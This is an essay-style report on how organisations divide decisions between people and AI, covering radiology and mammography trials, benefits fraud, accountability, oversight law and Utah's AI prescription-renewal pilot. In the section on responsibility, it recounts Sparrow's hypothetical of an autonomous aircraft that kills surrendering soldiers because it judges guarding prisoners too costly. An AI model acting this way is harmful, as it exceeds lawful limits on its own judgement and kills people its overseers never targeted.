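The method needs a lot of data on both what officials decided and what the right answer was. Its results can also go out of date, a problem that *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) addresses. If experienced officials retire, a rule trained on their decisions will keep sending their successors claims that only the retired officials could judge well.

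### Giving advice to a human decider

An organisation can also give every case to a person and show her the machine's output as advice. In theory this can't make her decisions worse, because she can ignore advice that doesn't help. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested this theory on 227 professional radiologists in an experiment first reported in 2023.

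The radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients from Stanford's hospital system in four ways: with no other information, with an AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The AI was trained on 224,316 X-rays but was never given a clinical history. The researchers scored the answers against the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists, because many of the medical conditions involved have no definitive test.

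The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Showing them its predictions moved their estimates closer to the AI's but did not make them more accurate on average. The predictions improved the radiologists' estimates when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and worsened them when it was uncertain, and these effects roughly cancelled out. Showing the radiologists the clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average distance from the specialists' verdict by 4%.

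Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how radiologists update their beliefs:

log(final odds) = *b* × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + *d* × log(own odds)

The strength of the evidence is the factor by which it should multiply the odds of disease. A perfect reasoner would have *b* and *d* equal to 1, and would count only what the AI adds to what she already knows. The researchers estimated *b* at 0.26 and *d* at 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI's prediction far too little weight. They also treated it as independent evidence, although it was based on the same X-ray they had looked at.

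The second mistake can make a radiologist adjust her estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose a condition affects 12.5% of patients, and the AI puts one patient's chance at 30%. Taken alone, that prediction triples the odds, from 1:7 to 3:7. But the radiologist has already noticed a faint shadow and estimated a 20% chance. If the AI usually gives ill patients with such a shadow a much higher score, 30% is mildly reassuring, and she should lower her estimate to, say, 17%. If she treats the prediction as fresh evidence and uses the estimated weights, she raises her estimate to 28%.

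This is why assigning some cases entirely to the AI or to a radiologist can work better than having the AI assist. When the AI is confident, it does better alone than when a radiologist gives its prediction too little weight, and when it is uncertain, radiologists do better without seeing its prediction. Agarwal and colleagues compared the cost of errors and of radiologists' time under each arrangement, and found that most cases should go to the AI alone or to an unassisted radiologist. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, it would be better to give many more cases to a radiologist with AI assistance, so training might change how cases should be divided.

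Individual radiologists also differed from the average, and 48% of them did improve with the AI. The system dates from 2019, and the specialists' verdict isn't necessarily correct. The finding about confident and uncertain predictions is probably more useful in other settings than the exact division of cases.

### Designing the division from data

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, propose a way for a hospital or office to divide cases without trying dozens of arrangements. They measure *V*(*x*), the share of cases that people get right when told that the AI puts the chance of "true" at *x*. If the AI's probabilities are accurate, the AI alone would get a share *x* or 1 − *x* of those cases right, whichever is larger. The designer automates the cases where this share is higher than *V*(*x*).

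For example, suppose people judge 88% of statements correctly when told that each is "95% likely to be true". The AI alone would get 95% of these right, so it should decide. At "60% likely", the AI alone would get only 60% right, so people should decide if they get 72% right. The designer can divide cases this way without knowing why people respond as they do.

The researchers tested this online by asking people to judge whether statements were true or false. They used data from the first round to predict the accuracy of five arrangements, then tested the arrangements in a second. Every prediction was within 1.6 percentage points of the result. The best arrangement automated the cases where the AI was confident and gave people the rest along with the AI's assessment. Hiding the assessment made almost no difference, so nearly all the benefit came from dividing the cases well.

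When people had to make every decision, however, they clearly did better when they saw the machine's assessment. A signal with three levels, like a traffic light, worked about as well as the exact probability. An agency whose officials must by law decide each claim therefore has more reason to show them the machine's advice than one that can automate the easy claims. The radiology results are a reason to test this first.

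Like the radiologists, the fact-checkers gave the AI too little weight, but for a different reason. They were overconfident in their own information, while responding to the AI's information about as strongly as they should have. Training people to trust AI more would not address that overconfidence.

The original experiment used GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024. Agarwal and colleagues later used its data on people's responses to estimate the results with GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model of mid-2026, without running a new experiment. The best arrangement would still send a substantial share of statements to people, though far fewer than with GPT-4o, but would be only negligibly more accurate than full automation. Checking facts online also gives people little information the AI lacks, unlike a phone call with a claimant.

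### Combining judgements with a formula

People seem to have particular trouble weighing several pieces of evidence together, which a formula can do for them. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 comparisons between experts' predictions and those of simple statistical formulas, on matters such as whether a parolee would reoffend. The formula did at least as well in nearly all of them. Robyn Dawes showed in 1979 that even formulas that give every factor equal weight often beat experts. He thought people are good at choosing which facts matter and judging each one, but bad at combining them.

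An office can use this by treating the official's judgement as one input to a formula. She estimates the chance of fraud, the software makes its own estimate, and the formula, fitted to past cases, combines the two. Fitting it can show how reliable each estimate is and how far they overlap, which the radiologists misjudged.

The best way to combine a person's estimate with a machine's depends heavily on how much their evidence overlaps. Suppose 10% of claims are fraudulent, and the software gives one claim a 50% chance of fraud while the official gives it 30%. If they relied on entirely separate evidence, the combined chance would be 79%, higher than either estimate, because each would have independent grounds for rating the claim well above the 10% average. If the official looked only at records the software had already used, her 30% might add nothing, and the combined chance would stay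 at 50%. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) makes this overlap central to its theory of when AI advice helps a person and when it makes her decisions worse.

The radiology study gives a rough measure of the possible gain. The researchers used a formula to combine the AI's prediction with an estimate the radiologist made without seeing it. They measured accuracy as the share of pairs, each with one sick and one healthy patient, in which a method gave the sick patient the higher risk. The AI alone scored 85% and the formula 88%. The true gain may be slightly smaller, because the researchers fitted the formula to the same results they used to test it.

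Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, also found that information only the person has can help. In one of their experiments, an AI estimated house prices from a table of data, and people saw its estimate along with a photograph of the house. The photograph helped the person and the AI together do better than either alone. Because people combined the information themselves, the experiment supports using extra information more than it supports using a formula to combine judgments. They also cite older research in which forecasts improved when researchers combined a statistical forecast with one from someone who knew the context.

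In fact-checking, by contrast, collecting people's probability estimates and combining them optimally barely improved on a good division of cases. A formula for combining judgments is therefore most promising where the person has information that the machine lacks and can express it as a rating.

The official should give her estimate before she sees the software's. Otherwise the software's estimate will influence hers, and she may repeat its mistakes. Suppose the office averages two estimates that are each typically wrong by ten percentage points. If their errors are independent, the average is typically wrong by about seven points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging only reduces the typical error to about 9.5 points.

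Agarwal and colleagues point out in both studies that a formula also gives people a reason to exaggerate. An official who thinks a claim has a 20% chance of fraud, and knows the software is harsh, might enter 1% to protect the claimant. The office would then have to adjust its formula for exaggeration, and officials might adapt again.

### Requiring two keys

Some missile systems require two officers to turn their keys before a launch. A benefits office can apply the same rule to a person and a machine by suspending a benefit only if both independently flag the claim as fraudulent. Suppose the software wrongly flags 5% of honest claims, the official wrongly flags 10%, and each misses 10% of fraudulent claims. The table shows the results if their errors are independent.

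| Who must flag the claim | Honest claimants suspended | Fraudulent claims missed |
|---|---|---|
| The software | 5% | 10% |
| The official | 10% | 10% |
| Both | 0.5% | 19% |
| Either | 14.5% | 1% |

An honest claimant loses her benefit only if the person and the machine both err, which happens to 5% of 10% of honest claimants, or 0.5%. But a fraudulent claim gets through if either one misses it, so the office catches only 90% of 90% of fraudulent claims, or 81%.

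Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on the costs and on how common fraud is. Let *s* be the share of claims that are fraudulent, *H* the harm of a wrongful suspension and *L* the loss from a missed fraud. Compared with the software alone, the second key spares 4.5% of honest claimants and misses another 9% of frauds. Leaving aside the official's time, it does more good than harm when

*H*/*L* > 2*s*/(1 − *s*)

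If one claim in ten is fraudulent, two keys are worthwhile even when *H* is only about a fifth of *L*, so they are an easy choice. If half the objects approaching a military base are attacking drones, two keys are worthwhile only if wrongly shooting at a harmless object is more than twice as bad as letting an attacking drone through. The delay while the second person decides would further weaken the case for two keys.

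This protection is weaker when the software and the official make the same mistakes. Suppose 2% of honest claims contain a record that misleads both, such as a loan that looks like wages. If their overall error rates stay at 5% and 10% and their other errors are independent, they would agree to suspend about 2.2% of honest claimants, more than four times the 0.5% expected if all their errors were independent. Better software might not change this, but having the official phone the claimant could, because the official would no longer rely on the same record.

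Level 5 on the ten-level scale is formally a two-key rule, since the software recommends an action and nothing happens until the official approves it. In practice, she sees the recommendation first, so automation bias can lead her to approve it almost automatically. To get the full benefit of a two-key rule, the office would have to give her flagged claims with the flags removed, mixed with claims the software had cleared.

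If missing a case is worse than raising a false alarm, the office can let either the person or the machine trigger a closer look. The Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study did this with mammograms, X-ray images of the breast. Two radiologists read each one without knowing the AI's result, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. If the AI's score was above a set level, the case went to a consensus meeting even when neither radiologist had flagged it. The meeting limits extra false alarms because a flag leads only to a discussion.

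In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, one radiologist plus the AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists and recalled 4% fewer women for further tests.

### The MASAI trial of breast screening

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram, but many countries are short of radiologists. The Swedish MASAI trial tested a way to divide radiologists' time. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard double reading or AI-supported reading.

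*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) describes a procedure in which the AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists saw the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, they first read the images without marks and then saw the suspicious areas the AI had marked. A radiologist always made the final decision on whether to recall a woman.

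The arrangement combined advice with a form of deferral in which the AI chose only how many radiologists would read each image. It also deliberately used the radiologists' bias. Lång and colleagues expected that radiologists who knew the risk score would be more alert with high-risk images and less inclined to raise false alarms with the others.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the final results in January 2026. Their paper, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, reported on cancers that screening had missed. An *interval cancer* is one that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening. The table also includes the detection and workload figures from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025).

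| Result | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The trial mainly tested whether AI support would increase interval cancers by more than 20%, a limit set in advance. The estimate was 12% fewer interval cancers, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. The new arrangement was therefore acceptably safe by the trial's own standard, but the trial did not show that it reduces interval cancers. The 44% cut in readings is much more certain.

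The gain in sensitivity needs careful interpretation because it comes mostly from finding 76 more cancers at screening, while interval cancers fell by only 11. Some of the extra cancers would probably have appeared years later, so finding them early may save lives, but others might never have caused harm. Screening with AI found 68 cancers that had not yet spread into surrounding tissue, compared with 45 without it, and some cancers of this kind never become dangerous. However, about half of that increase was in high-grade cases, which makes overdiagnosis less of a worry. Later screening rounds should help to show how much of the gain is overdiagnosis.

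It is also unclear which part of the arrangement helped, because the trial changed the number of readers, gave them risk scores and marked suspicious areas all at once. The trial can't show that advice by itself improves radiologists' decisions, so it doesn't contradict the chest X-ray experiment. The radiologists all worked at one site, with one AI system and one type of mammography machine. Most were experienced, so a clinic with newer staff might get a different result.

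Results from the trial's first 80,000 women also show how full automation might work. In the AI group, 30,464 women had scores of 1 to 7, and radiologists found six cancers among them, about one per 5,000 readings. Letting the AI clear these women without a radiologist would have avoided about two-thirds of the remaining readings and might have missed six of the 244 cancers found. The trial didn't test that step. Many Swedish regions have already begun to use AI support in screening, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

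### Choosing an arrangement

Irons and colleagues suggest keeping people involved where a task is uncertain or depends on knowledge that nobody has written down. They also warn that people find it harder to spot a machine's mistakes as tasks become more complex, so human review may catch few mistakes even on a difficult task that needs it. They tried their criteria on only three scientific tasks.

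An organisation can also use different arrangements for different actions. A benefits office might let software approve straightforward claims, pass doubtful ones to officials, and require two approvals to suspend a payment. The table is a starting point for such choices, but the office would still need to test the arrangements it picks.

| Arrangement | Time available | Can the decision be undone? | Cost of each error | What the person knows that the machine doesn't |
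|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deferral | Too little to review every case | Yes, at least for cases the machine decides | Known well enough to set a threshold | Useful facts in a minority of cases that the machine can identify |
| Advice to a human decider | Enough to work through each case | Often not | Varies with the person affected | A lot, and different facts in each case |
| Formula with a human judgement | Enough for a separate judgement first | Either | Known well enough to set a threshold | Something she can express as a rating |
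| Two keys | Enough to wait for both | No, or only with difficulty | Wrongful action is much worse | Evidence from a separate source |
| Either can trigger a closer look | Enough for a second examination | Yes, because the first step is only a check | Missed action is much worse | Warning signs that the machine tends to miss |
| One or two reviewers, depending on risk | Enough for one review of every case | Often not | Missed action is worse, but false alarms also matter | Enough to judge most cases alone |

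## What reasons besides accuracy are there for a human to decide?

Suppose a benefits office finds that its software makes fewer mistakes than its officials, and that human review adds more errors than it removes. Many people would still object to letting the software stop a woman's rent money. They might want a person to be accountable for the decision, or think she deserves to put her case to a person. They might also doubt that a machine should weigh her rent against public money.

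### Someone to answer for the decision

Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that people can't fairly be blamed for what a learning machine does if they can no longer predict its behaviour. He concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept that nobody may be responsible for some of the harm the machines do.

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applied the problem to war by imagining an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft detects that they want to surrender, but calculates that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. Sparrow holds that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. He argues that an army owes its enemies at least this much respect, and that grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible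 and why.

He then considers who could be held responsible for the bombing. The programmers may have warned the buyer that the machine could attack the wrong targets, and they have less control over it the more it learns from experience. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. The commander accepts a risk when she sends out the aircraft, as she does when she fires artillery that may miss. But if the machine really chooses its own targets, she takes the blame for a choice she didn't make. Punishing the machine makes no sense unless it can suffer. Sparrow concludes that using such a weapon is unfair either to the people it kills or to the officer who takes the blame.

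Other philosophers think armies can solve this problem. In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke argues that the military chain of command can already share out responsibility for what a weapon does. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens suggest that a person of high enough standing could accept "blank check" responsibility in advance. This answers part of Sparrow's worry, because it is less unfair to blame a general for a risk she agreed to take, but her agreement gives her no more control over the weapon.

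Sparrow's argument also concerns machines that are much more independent than most of those in use. He accepted that the autonomous weapons of 2007 were like other long-range weapons that can go astray. The drone that hit Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 probably attacked a kind of object its developers had trained it to attack, in a city where its operators had sent it. If so, the developers and operators can be held responsible for the deaths.

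A welfare agency can likewise answer for its software by compensating the people harmed, explaining what happened and correcting the fault. It is harder to decide who deserves blame when dozens of people each made a small part of the decision. In Australia, a Royal Commission needed documents and witnesses to establish what ministers and officials had known about Robodebt, and a clerk's signature on every debt notice would not have helped much.

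Still, there is some value in having one person who made the choice. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a 2009 firefight in Afghanistan in which Ramos led a US Army Ranger platoon. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all seemed to confirm an enemy position, so he authorised his men to fire. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos immediately told his commander that it was his decision and his responsibility.

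He argues that AI should inform lethal decisions in close ground combat but not make them, although autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean. His main reason, that machines lack judgement, is a claim about their ability and might turn out to be wrong. He also says AI might have prevented his own mistake by pointing out contradictions in the evidence. But his story gives another reason, unrelated to accuracy. He could answer for the order because he had weighed the evidence and could have refused to give it.

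### The moral crumple zone

A reviewer who has no real power to refuse may still get the blame for a failure. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The reviewer takes the blame, which protects the system and the organisation behind it.

In March 2018 an Uber test car that was driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the operator in the driver's seat, had been looking at her phone. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Federal investigators blamed her inattention but also criticised Uber, partly for doing too little about operators' tendency to stop paying attention. Vasquez was at fault, but she was the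 only person convicted, even though she had little influence over the car's design or the way Uber organised its tests.

*AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) cites a warning that involving patients in decisions made with AI could make them, as well as their doctors, scapegoats for the system's failures.

If a claimant loses her flat, the benefits office can point to the official's approval, even though it gave the official only 84 seconds for each claim, too little time to read the file. The argument from responsibility therefore supports a human decision only when the person has enough time, information and authority to deserve the blame. Otherwise, it is a better argument for holding the agency and its managers responsible.

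### Meaningful human control

Campaigners against autonomous weapons often demand *meaningful human control*, a phrase that people interpret in many ways. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for it. The first, *tracking*, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of the situation. The second, *tracing*, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and to recognise that others can rightly hold her responsible for its effects.

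One way to check tracking is to change a fact that ought to matter and see whether the outcome changes. The office may have good reason to suspend a claimant's benefit if an undeclared £400 deposit is wages, but not if it is a repaid loan. Suppose the software suggests a suspension in both cases because it has data only on the deposit, and the official approves both because her screen shows nothing else. The office then fails the tracking condition, even though a person approved each suspension.

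It can also fail the tracing condition if nobody knows enough to answer for the result. The official may not know what the software can detect. Its developers know, but think that someone at the office investigates every claim. The manager who bought it understands neither the software nor the officials' work.

A system can also meet both conditions without anyone approving its individual actions. A driverless airport shuttle does so if it stops whenever something blocks the track, and if engineers who understand its limits accept responsibility for running it.

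The tracking condition depends on which reasons count. If the relevant reason for Robodebt was to save money, its software tracked that reason quite well. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mean moral reasons, so someone has to decide which ones matter, and people will disagree. The conditions are also hard to turn into a score. An auditor can still use them to ask which facts would change a decision and which person understands the system well enough to answer for it.

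### A fair hearing

A person can listen to a claimant, give her reasons for the decision and notice that her case is unusual. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) recounts the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into it.

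*The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) proposes three factors for judging whether a rule gives people like Taylor enough consideration: how much it takes the individual into account, how uncertain its conclusions about her are, and how much harm a mistake would do. A program that suspends benefits because of a single deposit does badly on all three. It uses one fact about the claimant, can't distinguish a loan from wages, and may cause her to lose her home. But a better program might do well enough, so these factors don't always require a human decision.

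Huq doubts that anyone should have a general right to a human decision. He argues that human decisions can be as opaque as a machine's, since people often can't explain how they reached a conclusion. He also doesn't accept that a human decision always shows more respect. An official with a huge caseload may judge a claimant in a few moments, or dislike her, and some people might prefer an impersonal machine to having a powerful stranger examine their failings.

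Huq's other objection is that human review can make a system worse for the people it is meant to protect. In 2005 the US Supreme Court ruled that federal judges no longer had to follow the sentencing guidelines, which worked like a simple algorithm. According to Huq, differences between judges' sentences then rose sharply, and in some places almost doubled.

Appeals can also help the wrong people. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* gives the example of wealthy parents who challenge low grades that their children deserved. Suppose a program gives 50 of 1,000 students a grade that is too low and grades the rest correctly. Parents file 200 appeals, but only ten concern wrong grades. If reviewers correct eight of those ten but wrongly raise 19 (10%) of the other 190 grades, the number of wrong grades rises from 50 to 61, and 42 of the 50 students who were graded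 too low still have the wrong grade.

Huq would instead give people a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision". In statistics, a program is well calibrated if about 70% of the claims it gives a 70% chance of fraud are fraudulent. Huq uses the phrase more broadly, to include due process, privacy and equality. He would also keep machines out of decisions that require moral judgement and those where there is nothing suitable to predict, such as evaluating employees whose performance nobody can measure well.

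Statistical calibration alone would not have helped Taylor, because a program can be well calibrated across thousands of applicants and still have the wrong record for one of them. Someone in her position needs a way to have the missing fact considered in the decision.

That doesn't necessarily require a human to make the final decision. Software could read the letter from the claimant's sister and reassess the claim, which is much more practical with current language models than it was when Huq wrote. A person is needed more when the facts are clear but the rule gives a bad result. Huq considers mercy a poor basis for a right, because nobody is entitled to it. But a claimant may want something else. If a rule against hidden earnings also catches repaid loans, she can reasonably ask for an exception that serves the rule's purpose.

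### Choosing which errors to risk

Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that decisions about people involve moral and emotional considerations that algorithms aren't ready to handle and may never be. They also think automated decisions rely too much on what can be counted, which can change the nature of the decision. For example, a benefits office may want to know whether a claimant meant to deceive it, but measure only whether her records match. Solove and Matsumi don't think adding a human reviewer is an easy solution, because people often review algorithms badly.

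Even when a program predicts well, somebody has to decide how to weigh one kind of error against another. Data can help the office estimate how many honest claimants will lose their homes at a given threshold, but it can't determine how many such losses are acceptable to prevent a given amount of fraud. People with authority to act for the public should make that choice.

This is a good reason for human control of the rule, but a weaker one for having an official decide every claim. If each official weighed the two errors differently, they would apply different thresholds, and whether a claimant kept her rent money could depend on who opened her file. If the agency sets and publishes one threshold, it treats like cases alike and gives the public a chance to object.

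Medical treatment is different because the patient bears most of the consequences. Patients with the same QRISK score, for example, may reasonably choose differently, and a single threshold would impose one answer on all of them. There is a strong argument here for having a human decide each case, but that human should be the patient, advised by a doctor or a program.

Human control of the rules doesn't ensure that the rules are good. People chose income averaging for Robodebt and kept using it after tribunals had rejected it, so the public also needs a way to check the people who write the rules.

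### Green's case against relying on oversight

Green (2021) examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and found two flaws. First, people mostly can't do the checking that the policies depend on. Second, the policies make faulty or controversial algorithms seem acceptable, because a person is supposed to catch the mistakes. Agencies and vendors can then avoid responsibility for the harm, while the people operating the system take the blame, as in Elish's crumple zone.

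The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that a COMPAS risk score may inform a sentence but not determine it. That condition does little good if judges use the score badly, and it can make it easier to avoid asking whether courts should use the score at all.

Green wants to put the burden of proof on the agency. The agency would first have to justify using an algorithm and show evidence that its proposed human oversight works. The public would then review that case through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with the public's approval. A benefits office could no longer defend its software simply by promising that an official would approve every suspension.

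The first stage is fairly easy to defend, since the agency holds the data and can run the tests. It also leaves room for good reviewers such as Allegheny County's hotline workers, who noticed when their tool's scores were too low. The second is riskier because the public may reject a tool that works. In 2018 Flint, Michigan, stopped using a program that was very good at finding defective water pipes. Huq recounts that the city gave in to community pressure and went back to having people choose, which had a much lower hit rate. Residents may have cared about something besides the hit rate, such as whether every street got checked, but leaving unsafe pipes in the ground is a serious harm.

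Green's proposal also requires evidence about the new algorithm but not about the service it would replace. If officials take ten weeks to decide a claim and make many mistakes, a long approval process also harms the people who must keep relying on them. An agency could reduce this problem by publishing the same evidence about its existing service.

### What the law requires

Current and proposed laws differ in how much they ask of the person.

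| Law | What it demands |
|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 (EU) | A human decision by default, with exceptions that often include a later appeal to a person |
| AI Act Article 14 (EU) | A human able to intervene |
| Directive 3000.09 (US military) | Human judgement over the use of force, but not a human decision on each target |
| Senate committee draft of June 2026 (US military) | A human able to intervene, and a human decision to launch nuclear weapons |
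| California's 2026 ban on AI-only firing decisions | A human decision |

If a company relies on Article 22's exceptions for contracts or consent, the person affected can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. The machine can still decide first, and a person need only step in when asked. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* says that this effectively mandates a human in the loop, which is too strong if the phrase means approving each action. A benefits office would more likely rely on the exception for decisions authorised by law, which calls for "suitable measures" to protect people but doesn't list them.

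The European Commission's proposed change, which is not yet law, would let a company automate a decision needed for a contract even if a person could have made it.

Article 14 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems, which include many of those used for benefits, credit and employment. Providers must design these systems so that their overseers can understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, reject an output and stop the system. The article does not require a person to approve every output. The main exception is identifying people remotely by their faces or other physical features, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The Act does not cover military systems.

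Calero Valdez, Heine and colleagues (2024), in *The European Commitment to Human-Centered Technology*, warned before the final text appeared that many of the Act's terms were too vague. For instance, the Act required information about a system's accuracy and limitations without specifying how much detail. Companies now have longer to work this out, because the EU has postponed the high-risk duties, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

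The US military's Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that this phrase has lacked a clear definition. A commander might exercise that judgment by choosing the area and type of target before launch, then let the weapon find the target itself. The directive doesn't ban such weapons, which is partly why the words "any lawful use" mattered so much in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

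The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill, finished on 10 June 2026, would make the requirement more specific. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene in or end its operation, and take manual control through fail-safe mechanisms. The weapon would also have to record how it selected targets, which would help investigators trace responsibility. A drone with no radio link, like those recovered in Ukraine, would probably not meet these requirements because nobody could stop it after launch.

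The draft would ban the use of AI or autonomous systems for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but not the use of AI to choose nuclear targets. It would also require the Pentagon's testing office to check that autonomous weapons work in realistic conditions, though the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. These provisions are not yet law. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

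California's rule is closer to Article 22, because it aims to stop employers from leaving a dismissal to AI alone. In October 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill with a similar rule. A ban on AI-only decisions has the weakness that the SCHUFA case exposed in European law. If a manager signs every dismissal the software recommends, a court may have to decide whether she made any decision.

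## What should be shown before a human gives up the final decision?

An organisation has to choose when to let software decide alone, even where the law allows it. One cautious approach is *staged release*, in which people hand over a decision in steps and check the results before each step. Utah has used a version of this approach since January 2026 for programs that prescribe medicine.

### From silent trial to sampling

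A program that renews prescriptions could go through five stages.

| Stage | What happens to a request | What the organisation can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | The program records a decision that nobody sees, and a doctor decides as usual | How often the two agree when neither influences the other |
| Advice | The doctor sees the program's suggestion and decides | Whether the suggestion improves her decisions |
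| Approval of each case | The program decides, but a doctor must approve before anything happens | Which errors doctors notice |
| Review afterwards | The decision takes effect at once, and a doctor checks every case later | What happens when nobody stands between the program and the patient |
| Sampling | A doctor checks only a share of cases | Whether the program is getting worse |

On the ten-level scale, the program rises from level 1 in the silent trial to level 4, then 5, and finally 7 or above.

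The silent trial gives the cleanest comparison because the doctor doesn't see the program's answer, so automation bias can't affect her decision. Once she is approving the program's decisions, some of her agreement may be habit. But a silent trial can't show how people behave when the program's answer counts. Patients may learn which replies get them a renewal, and doctors may start approving decisions without reading them. Running one stage for longer therefore doesn't fully make up for skipping another.

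### Doctronic's prescription renewals

Doctronic's program renews prescriptions that a licensed clinician has already written. The patient proves her identity and photographs the label, and the program asks about side effects, other medicines and recent tests. It then renews the drug for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. Doctronic justifies the pilot partly by pointing to delays, since all but five of Utah's counties have too few primary-care doctors in at least part of the county.

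The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, sets out three phases. In the first, a Utah doctor reviews each prescription renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. In the second, which covers 1,000 patients, the program sends renewals by itself and doctors review every one afterwards. In the third, doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month.

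The plan has no silent trial. Doctronic's proposal instead cites a study of 500 urgent-care consultations in which its AI and the doctors chose the same treatment plan in 99.2% of cases. Two of the company's founders co-wrote the study, and treating a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether a patient should stay on a blood-pressure tablet.

Accounts differ on how long the first phase lasts. The agreement refers to the first 250 patients, but the state's AI office says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that the original rule was 250 prescriptions in total. The office says it has since changed the rule, and each group of drugs now needs 250 prescriptions of its own and the office's approval before it can advance.

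In May 2026, the state published results for the first five months. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives them as percentages, which are converted below to numbers per 1,000 requests.

| Program's decision | First doctor's view | Requests per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | Agreed | 655 |
| Renew | Wanted more information | 65 |
| Pass to a doctor | Agreed | 193 |
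| Pass to a doctor | Thought the program too cautious | 87 |

The first doctor agreed with 91% of the renewals that the program recommended. When she disagreed, a second doctor reviewed the case, and overall at least one of the two approved 97% of the renewals. Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026), a blog post that calls the results "very reasonable", quotes only the 97%. The 91% better reflects how the program compares with a single doctor, because the second opinions could only raise the program's score.

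Suppose the second doctors had looked at every renewal and had also objected to 9% of them. They upheld the first doctor's objection in 3% of all renewals, so they would have objected to another 6% that she had approved. Both doctors would then have approved only 85% of the renewals.

According to the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, reviewers agree with the program as often as they agree with each other. That is a sensible standard for decisions on which competent doctors differ. But the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, and the company gains if its program advances. They also judged each case from the history the program had collected, so if the program failed to ask about dizziness, the reviewers probably wouldn't know about it either. The state has since started an independent evaluation.

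About three months after the launch, the AI office wrote in *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic rated its disagreements with doctors as minor-to-moderate risk at most. Outside testers who tried to trick the program had found possible weaknesses. The office did not yet have robust evidence that the pilot benefited patients.

### The licensing board's objection

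The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the agreement only after the pilot had started, and in a letter of 20 April it urged the state to suspend the pilot immediately. Besides wrong approvals, the board was concerned about losing the chance to reassess patients at renewal, since someone who keeps refilling a prescription without assessment may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. The American College of Physicians added that agreement between the program and its reviewers does not by itself show that the program is safe to use independently.

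The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) kept the pilot running because a doctor was still reviewing every refill. This was a fair answer about the immediate danger, but the board's argument applies mainly to the later phases, when nobody will review a refill in advance. The campaign group Public Citizen (2026) similarly complained that staged pilots in general make human review occasional instead of continuous.

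The state responded to some criticism by forming a working group with the board, removing the drugs butalbital and flecainide from the program's list, and introducing the rule of 250 prescriptions per drug group.

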